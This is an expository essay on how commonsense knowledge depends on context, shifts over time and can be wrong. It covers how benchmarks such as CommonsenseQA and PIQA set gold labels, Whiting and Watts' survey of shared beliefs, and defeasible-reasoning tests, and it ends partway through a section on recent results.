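# Why commonsense knowledge depends on context, changes over time and is often wrong, and what that means for testing machine common sense

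## What commonsense knowledge is and how machines are tested on it

Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge that most members of a community have without special training and expect one another to have, such as that water runs downhill or that rain makes roads slippery. People seldom state such things because they assume others already know them. This makes commonsense knowledge harder for an artificial intelligence (AI) program to learn from text.

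Researchers use benchmarks to measure how much of this knowledge an AI model has. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for scoring and comparing models. The answer counted as correct for each question is its gold label, and the gold labels together make up the answer key. Annotators supply or check the labels. Most are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

Research on machine common sense is nearly as old as AI itself. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts instead of rewriting its code. McCarthy's criterion was that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and already knows. This criterion does not require the starting facts to be true or widely believed. A program that starts from the premise that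 the Sun circles the Earth every day would satisfy it by concluding that the Sun will come round again tomorrow.

Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on content, meaning knowledge of time, space, physical interactions and people. Nobody needs to look up the answers to their sample questions, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. They also stressed that commonsense reasoning almost always yields conclusions that are "reasonable given what is known, but not guaranteed to be correct". Someone who sees a six-foot person carrying a two-foot person, and hears that they are father and son, knows at once which is which, although the inference is not logically certain. They complained that the field had essentially no benchmarks, though at least one already existed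 and several large ones followed within four years.

### Three accounts of the term

Researchers agree on examples of commonsense knowledge but not on a definition. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveyed how researchers describe the concept and found that, outside a handful of foundational works, papers spend a sentence to a paragraph on it and name no defining feature. Most cite a 2004 article by Liu and Singh on ConceptNet, a large network of everyday facts. That article describes commonsense as basic facts and understandings "possessed by most people".

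That description defines common sense by how widely it is believed, so whatever nearly everyone knows qualifies. Another account defines it by mutual expectation, as what the members of a community take for granted in dealing with one another. Douglas Lenat, who led the construction of the hand-built knowledge base Cyc, observed that stating a commonsense assertion to another person would likely confuse or insult them. That reaction makes sense only if each person expects the other to know the assertion already. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) combines the two accounts, describing commonsense as simple facts that nearly everyone knows and hardly ever states, because they assume that others know them too.

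Wide belief and mutual expectation are nonetheless different conditions. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) separates shared knowledge, which each person has, from common knowledge, where each person also knows that everyone else knows, and knows that everyone knows that, without end. No one can check an infinite chain. Following the psychologist Herbert Clark, the paper therefore defines common ground through a basis *s* for a belief *p*. The belief is common ground if and only if

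- everyone has the information that *s* holds;
- *s* indicates to everyone that everyone has this information; and
- *s* indicates to everyone that *p*.

If several people stand together in heavy rain, *s* can be the rain and *p* the slipperiness of the road, and none of them needs to ask whether the others have noticed.

A third account adds truth, defining common sense as what is true and so obvious that no competent adult would dispute it. Few writers put it that plainly. Do and colleagues quote McCarthy, who in 2002 described common sense as an ability to take facts into account, and Davis, who called it "largely sensible", a phrase that allows exceptions, in a 2024 survey of benchmarks. The idea is clearer in the test questions. When a pin is pulled out of a carrot, the hole is in the carrot, even if most people answer that it is in the pin.

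The belief that the Sun goes round the Earth shows how the accounts of common sense can disagree. In a medieval town, nearly everyone believed it and could expect their neighbours to believe it too, so it was common sense by wide belief and by mutual expectation. But it was false, so it was never common sense on the account that requires truth. If most townspeople in a later generation privately concluded that the Earth moves, but each assumed the neighbours still thought otherwise, the new belief would be common sense by wide belief but not by mutual expectation, because nobody could take it for granted in conversation.

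Commonsense knowledge can be defined as what people widely believe and expect one another to believe. This definition doesn't require the beliefs to be true, so "knowledge" loosely includes false beliefs, as it does in *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground*.

The boundary between common sense and facts that people learn from school or reference books is also unclear. Do and colleagues call the latter "referenced" knowledge. "London is in the south of England", one of McCarthy's own examples of common sense, is arguably referenced, since it concerns a specific named place. Do and colleagues had three postgraduate researchers sort 100 questions from each of two well-known commonsense benchmarks. They estimated that 27% of CommonsenseQA (give or take 9 points) and 56% of its yes/no successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0 (give or take 10), tested referenced knowledge. The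 features that best separated the categories were whether people learn the knowledge from their own experience and whether it rests on mutual belief. They acknowledge that the sample is small and the sorting partly subjective. Davis has described the alternative of accepting that the boundary is too vague to draw and studying world knowledge in general.

Most benchmark makers have in effect taken that looser approach. According to *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025), the designers of several language-understanding tests aimed to cover knowledge that most people have "regardless of cultural or educational background", in which they included common legal, political and cultural facts.

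### How a benchmark is made

Tests of machine common sense are usually multiple choice, with exactly one correct option per question, according to *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (2020). Designers rarely started from a theory of what common sense contains, and *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) calls many of the tests ad hoc.

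Five of these tests recur in the literature. *SemEval-2012 Task 7* (Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele, 2012) describes how COPA, the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, tests knowledge of everyday causes and effects. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) presents a general test built from the ConceptNet network. *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced Social IQa, which covers social situations, and *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) covers the handling of physical objects. In the test from *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), a model must continue short descriptions of events. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) still lists CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag and PIQA among the benchmarks for commonsense reasoning. The table paraphrases one item from each of the five tests. The COPA item is a sample from the benchmark's official page (Gordon, *Choice of Plausible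 Alternatives (COPA)*).

| Benchmark | Question | Options | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | A man broke his toe. What was the cause? | He got a hole in his sock; he dropped a hammer on his foot | The hammer |
| CommonsenseQA | Where along a river could an upright cup catch water in sunny weather? | Waterfall; bridge; valley; pebble; mountain | Waterfall |
| Social IQa | Alex has spilled the food she cooked all over the floor. What will she want to do next? | Taste the food; mop up; run around in the mess | Mop up |
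| PIQA | How do you make a pillow for outdoors? | Blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band; do the same with a trash bag | The trash bag |
| HellaSwag | A woman outside is chasing a dog, trying to bathe it. What happens next? | The real continuation and three machine-written ones | She gets the dog wet and it runs away again |

The COPA team wrote its own 1,000 questions. Larger benchmarks needed a cheaper source, so crowd workers wrote the questions from seed material. For CommonsenseQA, a worker saw a concept such as "river" and three others that ConceptNet links to it in the same way, here "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", all places on a river. For each of the three, the worker wrote a question that only that concept answered correctly. The other two served as wrong options, and the worker added two more. This produced 12,247 usable questions at 33 cents each. Ten of the 122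 workers wrote more than 85% of the questions.

Sap and colleagues took events such as "PersonX spills something on the floor" from ATOMIC, a collection of everyday causes and effects, and had workers turn each one into a small story with a question and correct answers. Bisk and colleagues found that without prompts people kept writing about forks and hammers, so they sent workers to instructables.com, a site of do-it-yourself instructions, for ideas. Each worker wrote a goal, a solution that works and a "trick", a similar solution that fails. HellaSwag needed no question writers because it uses passages from existing video captions and how-to articles, with the real next passage as the right answer.

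The difficulty of a multiple-choice question depends largely on its wrong options. When Talmor and colleagues replaced their carefully chosen wrong answers with random concepts, the accuracy of BERT-large, a language model from Google, rose from 56% to 92%. For Social IQa, workers wrote some of the wrong options as correct answers to a different question about the same story, so that a model could not spot them by style alone. A language model wrote the wrong options for HellaSwag. Researchers generated far more endings than they needed and repeatedly replaced those that another model could easily recognise as machine-written. The gold label is therefore the best of the options given, and a person might think of a better answer.

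Other people then check the label, and here practice varies a good deal:

- For COPA, two raters answered all 1,000 questions. Their agreement, corrected for what chance alone would produce, was 0.965 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team replaced the 26 disputed questions with new ones on which the raters agreed.
- For CommonsenseQA, two workers tried each question, and it stayed in if at least one of them chose the writer's answer. This removed 15% of the questions.
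- For Social IQa, three workers voted on each question, and five more voted on those reserved for development and testing. The majority answer became the gold label, and questions without a majority dropped out.
- For PIQA, the team removed questions with low agreement and disqualified annotators who often disagreed with the rest.
- For HellaSwag, workers rated how realistic each ending was. The team replaced machine-written endings that seemed realistic and kept the contexts with the highest agreement.

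In each case the makers treated disagreement as a defect in the question or in the annotator. They had a practical reason, since some disputed PIQA questions turned out to need specialist woodworking vocabulary. But the labels that remain can still reflect a preference rather than a fact. Bisk and colleagues note that in some PIQA pairs both solutions may be technically correct, and the more convenient one is labeled as the right answer.

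A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it picks the gold label. Papers usually print it next to a figure for "human performance", which is often the accuracy of a majority vote rather than of an ordinary person. The CommonsenseQA figure, 88.9%, comes from the majority vote of five workers on 100 questions. Zellers and colleagues also took the majority vote of five workers and report 95.6%. The PIQA figure, 94.9%, is a majority vote among annotators who had first scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. For Social IQa, three new workers answered samples of 900 questions, scoring 87% and 84%. Gordon and colleagues report 99% for COPA.

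Voting matters to these numbers. Suppose that each of five workers independently picks the gold label on 80% of two-option questions. At least three of the five will pick it with probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

A human score of 94% is thus possible even if each individual disagrees with the answer key on one question in five. Real workers tend to miss the same questions, so the actual boost is probably smaller. The figures also come from questions that had already passed a check for agreement.

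### The three properties and the argument from them

*The Odyssey of Commonsense Causality*, by Cui, Jin and colleagues (2024), surveys more than 200 papers on everyday cause and effect. In Appendix B.1, they define commonsense as "widely accepted knowledge" that helps most people understand the world. They agree that it is intuitive and universal, but list three other characteristics that they think people commonly ignore.

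*Contextual dependency* means that whether something counts as common sense varies with the context. For example, a thumbs-up signals approval in one culture but is rude in some others. The term also covers differences in situation, which are separate from differences in culture. Two people from the same town may answer differently because they picture different circumstances. Contextual dependency is also hard to reconcile with universality, unless "universal" means universal within a community.

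*Time-sensitiveness* means that common sense changes over time. Cui and colleagues cite the Earth-centred picture of the heavens, which was once common sense but has been replaced by the Sun-centred one. They also note that people who needed light used to turn to candles, but no longer did after electric bulbs spread.

*Error-proneness*, or "inherent uncertainties", means that people are liable to assert commonsense causal links that do not exist. Cui and colleagues infer this from the other two properties, but it does not strictly follow from them, so separate evidence is needed. The candle belief changed even though it was true in its day, and a belief could be false even if people everywhere had always held it.

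Set beside the way benchmarks are made, these properties yield an argument about what a score means:

1. Common sense varies with situation and culture, changes over time, and includes false beliefs, especially about causes.
2. The makers of a benchmark fix one gold label for each question, and that label stays the same for every model they or others test later.
3. The gold labels come from particular people, who wrote them or voted on them at a particular time and place.
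4. A model's score is the share of questions on which its answer matches the gold label.
5. Therefore, a score measures agreement with whoever made the key, at one time and place.

On a weak reading, the conclusion says only that a test measures agreement with the people who made its answer key. Premises 2 to 4, which describe procedure, are enough to support that, and the same is true of a spelling test, which measures agreement with the editors of a dictionary. The stronger reading is that this agreement may be poor evidence of common sense anywhere else, and that conclusion needs premise 1. The parts of premise 1 give different reasons to doubt a gold label. A label may be right only for a situation that the question leaves unstated, only in the annotators' own culture, or only until habits change. In these cases, a wider or more recent group of annotators would at least reveal the problem.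 But if everyone shares a false belief, adding annotators would only confirm the wrong label.

The main reply is that a large core of common sense does not vary in any of these ways. A hammer dropped on a toe hurts in every country, and it did a thousand years ago. On questions inside that core, an answer that agrees with a few crowd workers in 2018 also agrees with nearly everyone else, and it is correct. Someone who gives this reply can accept premises 2 to 4 and the weak reading of the conclusion. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how many of the questions on an actual benchmark lie inside the core.

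## How much of common sense people share

Researchers can measure the size of the shared core, at least roughly, by asking many people about many everyday statements. Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts, social scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, did so in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), for which 2,046 people rated 4,407 statements. Their abstract, which appears on CSSLab's *Mark Whiting* page, concludes that "collective common sense is rare". (CSSLab is the university's Computational Social Science Lab, which Watts founded.)

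Whiting and Watts began from the problem that the usual definition is circular, since it defines common sense as what all sensible people know and sensible people as those who have common sense. Treating common sense as whatever is self-evident does not help much, because people find different things self-evident. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) gives the example of James Beattie, a Scottish professor in the 1700s, whose list of commonsense truths included the principle that things equal to the same thing are equal to one another, but also the existence of God. Whiting and Watts let everyone rate the statements and counted the answers, without assuming who is sensible.

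### What people rated

*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) lists the seven sources of the statements, with examples. Two of the sources, ConceptNet and ATOMIC, also provided material for CommonsenseQA and Social IQa.

| Source | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| News media | 290 | A low covid positivity rate should allow for restrictions to be loosened |
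| US political campaign emails | 668 | We should support freedom transparency and accountability in our elections |
| Aphorisms from books | 709 | A doctor and a farmer know more than a doctor alone |
| ConceptNet | 581 | A ball is round |
| ATOMIC | 697 | If max attracts sam's attention then sam feels curious about max |
| Sentences that online participants completed | 630 | If alex sees a bat he will poke the bat |
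| Statements that participants wrote on a given topic | 832 | 5 is a lot bigger than 1 |

Whiting and Watts treated these claims only as candidates for common sense, as Liu (2024) explains in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides for a reading group. Someone had judged each one self-evidently true, or plausible enough to persuade others that it was.

The raters were crowd workers on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk, who took part in September 2022. Each saw 50 statements chosen at random, so each statement received about 23 ratings. For every statement, the rater answered two yes/no questions:

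- Do you agree with this statement?
- Do you think most people would agree with this statement?

The first question measures how widely people believe a statement, and the second measures whether they expect others to believe it. The second question covers only one level of shared knowledge. It doesn't cover whether people think others expect the same of them, or any of the levels beyond that. Neither question measures whether the statement is true.

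### Consensus, awareness and commonsensicality

Whiting and Watts turned the answers into three scores for each statement. Let *p* be the share of raters who agree with it.

- **Consensus** is *c* = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|. It is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when they all agree or all disagree.
- **Awareness**, *a*, is the share of raters who correctly predict which side the majority takes.
- **Commonsensicality** is *m* = √(*c* × *a*), the geometric mean of the other two.

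Nguyen and colleagues calculate the commonsensicality of the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country". Of the 22 people who rated it, 19 (86%) agreed, so consensus is 2 × |19/22 − 1/2|, or 73%. Since 21 of the 22 thought that most people would agree, awareness is 95%. Commonsensicality is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 83%.

Because commonsensicality is the geometric mean of consensus and awareness, a statement needs both to score well. Only 12 of 21 raters agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which gives a consensus of 14%. Even if all 21 had correctly predicted the majority opinion, the statement's commonsensicality would have been only 38%.

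Each person gets the same three scores. Consensus is the share of their 50 statements on which they gave the majority answer, and awareness is the share on which they correctly predicted that answer. Commonsensicality is the square root of the two multiplied together, so someone who gave the majority answer on 40 statements and predicted it on 42 would score √(0.80 × 0.84), or 82%.

The median score was 70% for statements and 79% for people, but these figures are on different scales. A person who tossed a coin for every answer would score around 50%, because they would still match the majority about half the time. If all the raters of a statement tossed coins, its consensus would be close to zero. If nine in ten raters predict the majority's answer correctly, a statement score of 70% would mean that about 77% of raters are in the majority. So on a typical statement in this collection, roughly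 a quarter of people disagree with the rest.

### Which statements and which people score high

Online participants also sorted the statements by type, such as fact or opinion, and physical or social. Those they classed as facts, such as "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", scored 9.4 points higher on average than opinions such as "Never go on trips with anyone you do not love". Nguyen and colleagues report that statements about the physical world also scored higher than those about social life, and literal statements higher than figures of speech. Plain, everyday statements such as "A grain of sand is very small" tend to score high.

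Scores also vary by subject. Liu lists technology, natural science and geography among the high-scoring subjects, and philosophy, social science and religion among the low-scoring ones. CSSLab's *How “Common” is Common Sense?* reports that people systematically overestimate how many others share religious beliefs, while their estimates on technical topics are almost perfect on average.

Statements that participants gave when asked for examples of common sense also scored higher than statements that people had presented as common sense in an argument. This is not surprising, since campaigns, for example, have a reason to present disputed views as obvious in their emails.

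The two averages differ by nine points, so many opinions could score higher than many facts. "Experience is imperative to run a country", which is not an observation about the physical world, reached 83%. The Taipei Times column therefore overstates the contrast between types of statement when it reports that concrete observations, such as that gravity makes things fall, were the only beliefs people shared.

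Differences between people were smaller than differences between statements. Age, gender, education, income and political leaning had little effect on a person's score. Social perceptiveness, which the researchers measured with a test of reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, did predict the score. So did performance on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer that a person must reject.

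Demographics have only a weak effect on how often people side with the overall majority, but groups that side with it equally often could still disagree with it about different things. If Democrats rejected the majority view on ten statements about policing and Republicans rejected it on ten about health care, their scores would be equal. But an answer key written by either group would be wrong for the other on those 20 statements.

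### How many beliefs a group shares

How much common sense a population has depends on how much agreement a belief needs to count. *Common Sense* (2024), a popular account of the study, reports that about 44% of the statements passed a cut-off of 75%, but only 6.6% passed when everyone had to agree. The 75% cut-off probably applies to the commonsensicality score, since 44% of statements scoring above 75 would fit a median of 70.

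The stricter figure amounts to about 290 statements, and it could be too high or too low because so few people rated each one. If raters misread or misclick 2% of the time, a statement that everyone accepts will get a unanimous yes from 23 raters only 63% of the time. A statement that one person in 20 rejects will still look unanimous 31% of the time. CSSLab's *New insights on common sense take the spotlight on Canadian radio*, a report on an interview with Whiting, makes the stronger claim that there is no set of knowledge on which everyone agrees. Ratings from 23 people per statement can neither establish that claim nor rule it out.

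Scores for single statements also don't show whether the same people agree each time. Three-quarters of a town might accept each of ten beliefs without any large group accepting all ten. Whiting and Watts therefore defined a second measure, "*pq* common sense", where *p* is a fraction of the people and *q* a fraction of the statements. It measures how large a group gives identical responses to a given fraction of the statements. If Ann and Ben respond alike to two statements out of three, and Carl responds differently from both of them every time, then two-thirds of the people share two-thirds of the statements. Responses count as identical only if the answers to both questions match, so two people who agree with a statement but differ on whether most others would agree do not share it.

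To calculate this, the researchers needed everyone's response to every statement, or about 9 million responses. They had 102,300, just over 1%. According to CSSLab, they trained a statistical model on the real responses and used it to predict the missing ones from facts about the rater and the statement. They then ran an algorithm that searches for groups of people who all agree about a group of statements. Liu explains that because the search takes so much computation, they ran it on 50 statements chosen to cover the whole range of commonsensicality.

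Most groups had few people or shared few statements. The largest group that shared a quarter of the 50 statements was about 8% of the population, and the largest that shared half was close to 0%. Liu reports that Whiting and Watts consider even these figures too high, partly because their model tended to overestimate agreement.

The figure of 8% is compatible with high agreement on each statement, because this measure requires people to match on every statement in a set, and small rates of disagreement add up quickly. A quarter of 50 statements is about 13. If 90% of people gave the popular response to each statement, and their responses were independent, only 25% would give it to all 13, and only 7% would give it to all the statements in a set of 25. If agreement on each statement were 99%, however, 88% of people would share all 13 and 78% would share all 25. A small *p* therefore counts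 against a very uniform set of beliefs across these 50 statements, but a smaller set of nearly universal ones could still exist.

Magubane (2024), in an article for the university's news service, reports the related finding that larger groups held fewer beliefs in common. This is true by definition, because adding a person to a group can remove a belief from the set that all its members share but can never add one. The data can still show how quickly the set shrinks.

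### How far the result depends on the statements and the raters

Any percentage of shared beliefs depends on which statements are on the list, and nobody has a complete list of common sense. If Whiting and Watts had added another 4,407 statements as plain as "A ball is round", and all of them had passed the 75% cut-off, the share that passed would have risen from 44% to 72% without anyone changing their mind.

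An article in the magazine Chronicles makes a similar but stronger objection, arguing that common sense is mainly the ability to judge well and that many of the rated statements were never common sense. One of them, that perception is the only source of knowledge, is a philosophical position. The article adds that people share countless assumptions that show in what they do, such as not letting infants play with sharp knives. The objection to the philosophical statements is fair. The point about shared assumptions is harder to answer, because such assumptions usually go unstated, so a collection of statements will tend to leave out the most widely shared beliefs. Asking participants directly for statements only partly corrects for this.

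Whiting and Watts can reply that they were studying what people call common sense, and that people use the term for disputed matters all the time. Watts told the Taipei Times columnist that when he served on a jury, the judge repeatedly told the jurors to rely on their common sense. Jurors have to decide whether a witness is believable or a fear was reasonable, and simple facts, such as that balls are round, don't help them do that. The low scores for social claims and opinions are informative about this use of the term.

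The mix of statements also explains only part of the result. Opinions made up 64% of the collection, but facts and opinions differed by only 9.4 points, so removing every opinion would raise the average score by about six points. Disagreement about the remaining statements would still be common. Some of it probably comes from poor wording. One statement from ATOMIC reads "If max accepts the job then max intends to to be employed", and a rater might reject it just because it sounds odd. Other statements are too sweeping. A person who knows what people buy at fast-food restaurants could still reject the claim that a customer's bag "will be full of food".

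In their later paper, Nguyen and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They write that scores depend on the kinds of statements people rate, and that their collection probably does not represent all human commonsense knowledge. For example, it largely lacks inferences about what other people are thinking. They propose a larger collection that follows an established classification of commonsense knowledge, covers several languages and includes more concrete tasks. They also point out that the method does not depend on this collection, so anyone who thinks the statements were badly chosen can apply the same formulas to better ones.

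The results also depend on who the raters were. All but 10 of the 2,141 people first recruited were from the United States, and the final sample was 81% white. About 62% had at least a four-year college degree, and Democrats outnumbered Republicans by almost two to one. Nguyen and colleagues state that "humans" in their paper means English-speaking workers on Mechanical Turk. A sample from one country would probably overstate how much the whole world agrees. Careless answers from paid workers would understate it, although the researchers kept only people who said they had answered honestly and not at random. The second question also left "most people" undefined, so a rater who was thinking of their own town, and was right about it, could still lose points for misjudging the majority on Mechanical Turk.

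Nguyen and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by repeatedly splitting the raters into two random halves and scoring the statements separately in each. The two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers interpret this moderate correlation as evidence that people differ in their commonsense beliefs. But each half had only about 12 ratings per statement, so chance alone would keep the correlation well below 1. The usual statistical correction for halving a sample gives an estimated reliability of about 0.75 for scores based on all the raters.

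The researchers have since tried to reach more people by opening a public website where anyone can take the survey. Gardiner, who writes for the lab, reports that it drew more than 100,000 visitors in one week. CURF's *Quantifying Common Sense* (2024) describes work on adding more languages. Because visitors choose to come, even a large number of them isn't necessarily representative, but they could provide many more ratings for each statement, including some from outside the United States.

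Nguyen and colleagues see this variation as a reason to doubt that commonsense benchmarks can have fixed gold labels. The evidence is strongest for social claims, opinions and general rules, where the person who wrote the answer key may well hold a minority view. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, which ask people to compare answers instead of accepting or rejecting a general statement. Someone might reject the statement "If a man broke his toe, he dropped a hammer on it", since there are many other ways to break a toe, but still choose the hammer over the hole in the sock as the more likely cause.

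## How the right answer depends on the situation

One way to tell whether a disagreement comes from the situation or from culture is to give both people all the facts and see whether they still disagree. If one person pictures a wine glass falling onto tiles and another pictures it falling onto thick carpet, they will disagree about whether it broke, but each would accept the other's answer after learning which floor the other had pictured. A cultural disagreement, such as the one about the thumbs-up, can remain even when both people picture the same scene.

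### Defaults and exceptions

The standard example is "birds fly". Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A conclusion that people draw in the normal case but withdraw when they learn of an exception is called a default. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, point out that sentences like "birds fly" are not statements about majorities. "Canadians are right-handed" is false, although most Canadians are right-handed, and people accept "ducks lay eggs" although only some ducks do.

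In deductive logic, adding premises never forces you to withdraw a conclusion. If a conclusion φ follows from a set of sentences Γ, it also follows from Γ together with any further set Δ. This property is called monotonicity. Default reasoning lacks this property, so logicians call it non-monotonic. They also call it defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn its conclusions.

A default conclusion can be right given what someone knows, even if they withdraw it when they learn more. A wine glass that falls off a table will probably break, but if it falls onto a trampoline, it probably won't. Suppose that of 100 glasses that fall, 90 land on something hard and 80 of those break, while 10 land on something soft and one of those breaks. Someone who knows only that a glass fell is right to put the chance of breakage at 81%, and someone who also knows that it landed on something soft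 is right to put it at 10%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways new information can defeat a conclusion. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as seeing the glass whole on the shelf the next morning. An undercutting defeater only removes the support for the conclusion. For example, learning that the glass is made of an unfamiliar material leaves little reason to expect it to break, but gives no particular reason to expect it to survive.

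Writing the exceptions into a rule doesn't prevent us from having to withdraw conclusions, because the list of exceptions has no natural end. A falling glass breaks unless it lands on something soft, or is made of plastic, or falls only a centimetre, or someone catches it. These exceptions have exceptions of their own, since a trampoline might have a paving slab on it. McCarthy called this the qualification problem. In his example, crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars that are present, unbroken and the right size for the boat, and a critic can always think of one more requirement. *The Egg Cracking Problem* (Chavez, 2001) presents a challenge for AI programs in which a cook cracks a raw egg against a glass bowl. Its description of what follows begins with "Properly performed", a phrase used in place of a list of conditions that nobody could complete.

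Causes have the same problem. In their survey, Cui and colleagues note that "rain makes roads slippery" leaves out the type of road and how hard it rains, and that exercise, which is usually healthy, can be dangerous for someone with a heart condition. They give a formula, which they credit to the philosopher John Dupré, that averages over the possible background conditions *B*. A cause *C* must make its effect *E* more likely on average:

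Σ P(*E* | *C*, *B*) × P(*B*) > Σ P(*E* | not *C*, *B*) × P(*B*)

To use the test, someone would have to list every relevant condition and estimate how common each one is, so Cui and colleagues suggest keeping only the conditions that matter most, with a penalty for each one added. Even a perfect average would be a poor guide to a particular case. "Exercise improves health" can easily pass the test and still be bad advice for a heart patient.

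### How AI researchers represented exceptions

Researchers had formal ways to handle defaults by 1980. In default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced that year, the rule about birds reads:

bird(*x*) : flies(*x*) / flies(*x*)

This means that if *x* is a bird, and nothing known contradicts the claim that *x* flies, a program may conclude that *x* flies. McCarthy's alternative, circumscription, uses a special term, *Ab*, for "abnormal":

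for every *x*, if bird(*x*) and not *Ab*(*x*), then flies(*x*)

The program then assumes that as few things as possible are abnormal. A person can add an exception by stating that penguins are abnormal, without changing the original rule. This makes exceptions easier to manage, but somebody still has to tell the program that penguins are exceptions.

Defaults can also conflict. Kirkpatrick and Sterken describe the best-known case, the Nixon diamond. By default, Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, but Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Reiter's logic allows two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not, and the rules don't favor either. A test question with this structure would have no single right answer.

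McCarthy later proposed treating contexts as objects that a program can reason about. He wrote *ist*(*c*, *p*) to mean that the statement *p* is true in the context *c*. For example, "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Other rules specify when a program may carry a statement from one context into another. McCarthy thought there was no outermost context in which every assumption is spelled out, much as there is no complete list of exceptions.

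Cyc's builders applied a similar idea by dividing its knowledge into microtheories, separate sets of assertions that are each assumed true in their own context. One microtheory can hold that vampires don't exist while another, about a novel, holds that Dracula is a vampire. The two don't clash because the program doesn't combine them. A microtheory can also inherit assertions from a more general one, so nobody has to restate basic facts about space and time in each. But someone must choose the right microtheory for a question. When a benchmark question doesn't specify its context, each reader has to choose one.

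Later collections of everyday facts mostly dropped these methods. *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) notes that ATOMIC, the source for Social IQa, and ConceptNet, the source for CommonsenseQA, contain rules about generic situations but do not detail the exceptions.

### Tests that add a sentence

Rudinger and colleagues built a test in which the situation changes. Each item has a premise, a conclusion that is plausible but not certain, and an added sentence called the update. An update is a weakener if most people would find the conclusion less likely after reading it, and a strengthener if they would find the conclusion more likely. For example, "The drinking glass fell" suggests that the glass broke, but the update that it fell onto a pile of laundry is a weakener.

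Crowd workers wrote updates of both kinds for conclusions from three existing collections. They were told not to contradict the premise or simply deny the conclusion. In Rudinger and colleagues' first task, a language model had to sort updates into weakeners and strengtheners. In the second, it had to write them.

| Source of conclusion | Conclusion | Weakener | Sorting: RoBERTa / people | Writing: GPT-2 XL / people |
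|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo captions | A man in a workshop is working | He is in pajamas, chuckling | 82% / 84% | 64% / 83% |
| ATOMIC | Someone gave a pool party to see friends | It was a family reunion | 78% / 78% | 62% / 78% |
| Social norms | You should help with family funeral costs | You can't afford to | 86% / 88% | 68% / 87% |

By 2020, models could already sort updates about as well as people, but were clearly worse at writing them. The sorting scores probably overstate the models' ability. A version of RoBERTa given only the update, without the premise or conclusion, still got 65% to 72% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Crowd workers had evidently left clues in how they worded the two kinds of update.

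This design makes an ordinary question less ambiguous because it asks only about the direction of a change. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of a group of people sitting around a rectangular table. One reader might put the chance that they are in a work meeting at 60% and another at 20%, but both will lower it if they learn that the people are toddlers. The update also shows that both readers had been picturing adults. Still, when three new workers rated each weakener, they reached no agreement on 10% to 18% of them, depending on the collection. Judging an update also takes common sense. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, note that "Rob is late for work because he missed the bus" becomes less likely if Rob cycles to work. Learning that he rides a tricycle weakens the claim less, because adults don't ride tricycles and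 children don't go to work.

*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to causes. Its benchmark, δ-CAUSAL, contains about 8,000 cause-and-effect pairs, with 11,245 "supporters" that strengthen the link between cause and effect and as many "defeaters" that weaken it. In one example, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The cost of rebuilding strengthens the link, and generous aid from neighbouring countries weakens it.

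The benchmark mainly tested formulas that measure the strength of a causal link. Such a formula should give a higher number when a supporter is added and a lower one when a defeater is added. CEQ, a formula based on how often words occur together, moved the right way for 83% of supporters but only 18% of defeaters, so it treated almost any extra information as support. ROCK, another existing formula, had the opposite fault. CESAR, the researchers' own formula, got 85% of supporters and 76% of defeaters right. The researchers also had experts judge arguments written by people and by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The experts accepted 93% of the people's supporters and 95% of their defeaters, compared with 88% and 84% of the model's.

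Every effect in δ-CAUSAL comes months, years or centuries after its cause, because annotators found it hard to think of defeaters for effects that came sooner. This choice favours causal links that other events can interrupt. The annotators' difficulty also suggests that some immediate links, such as the one between a dropped hammer and a sore toe, have few exceptions that people can easily think of.

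### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests often use invented words, so that a model can't answer from memory. Allaway and McKeown asked models whether a made-up kind of cat would share a property of cats, and whether further facts strengthened or weakened that conclusion. The best of 12 models scored only about 0.64 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The models generally did better when new facts strengthened the conclusion than when they weakened it.

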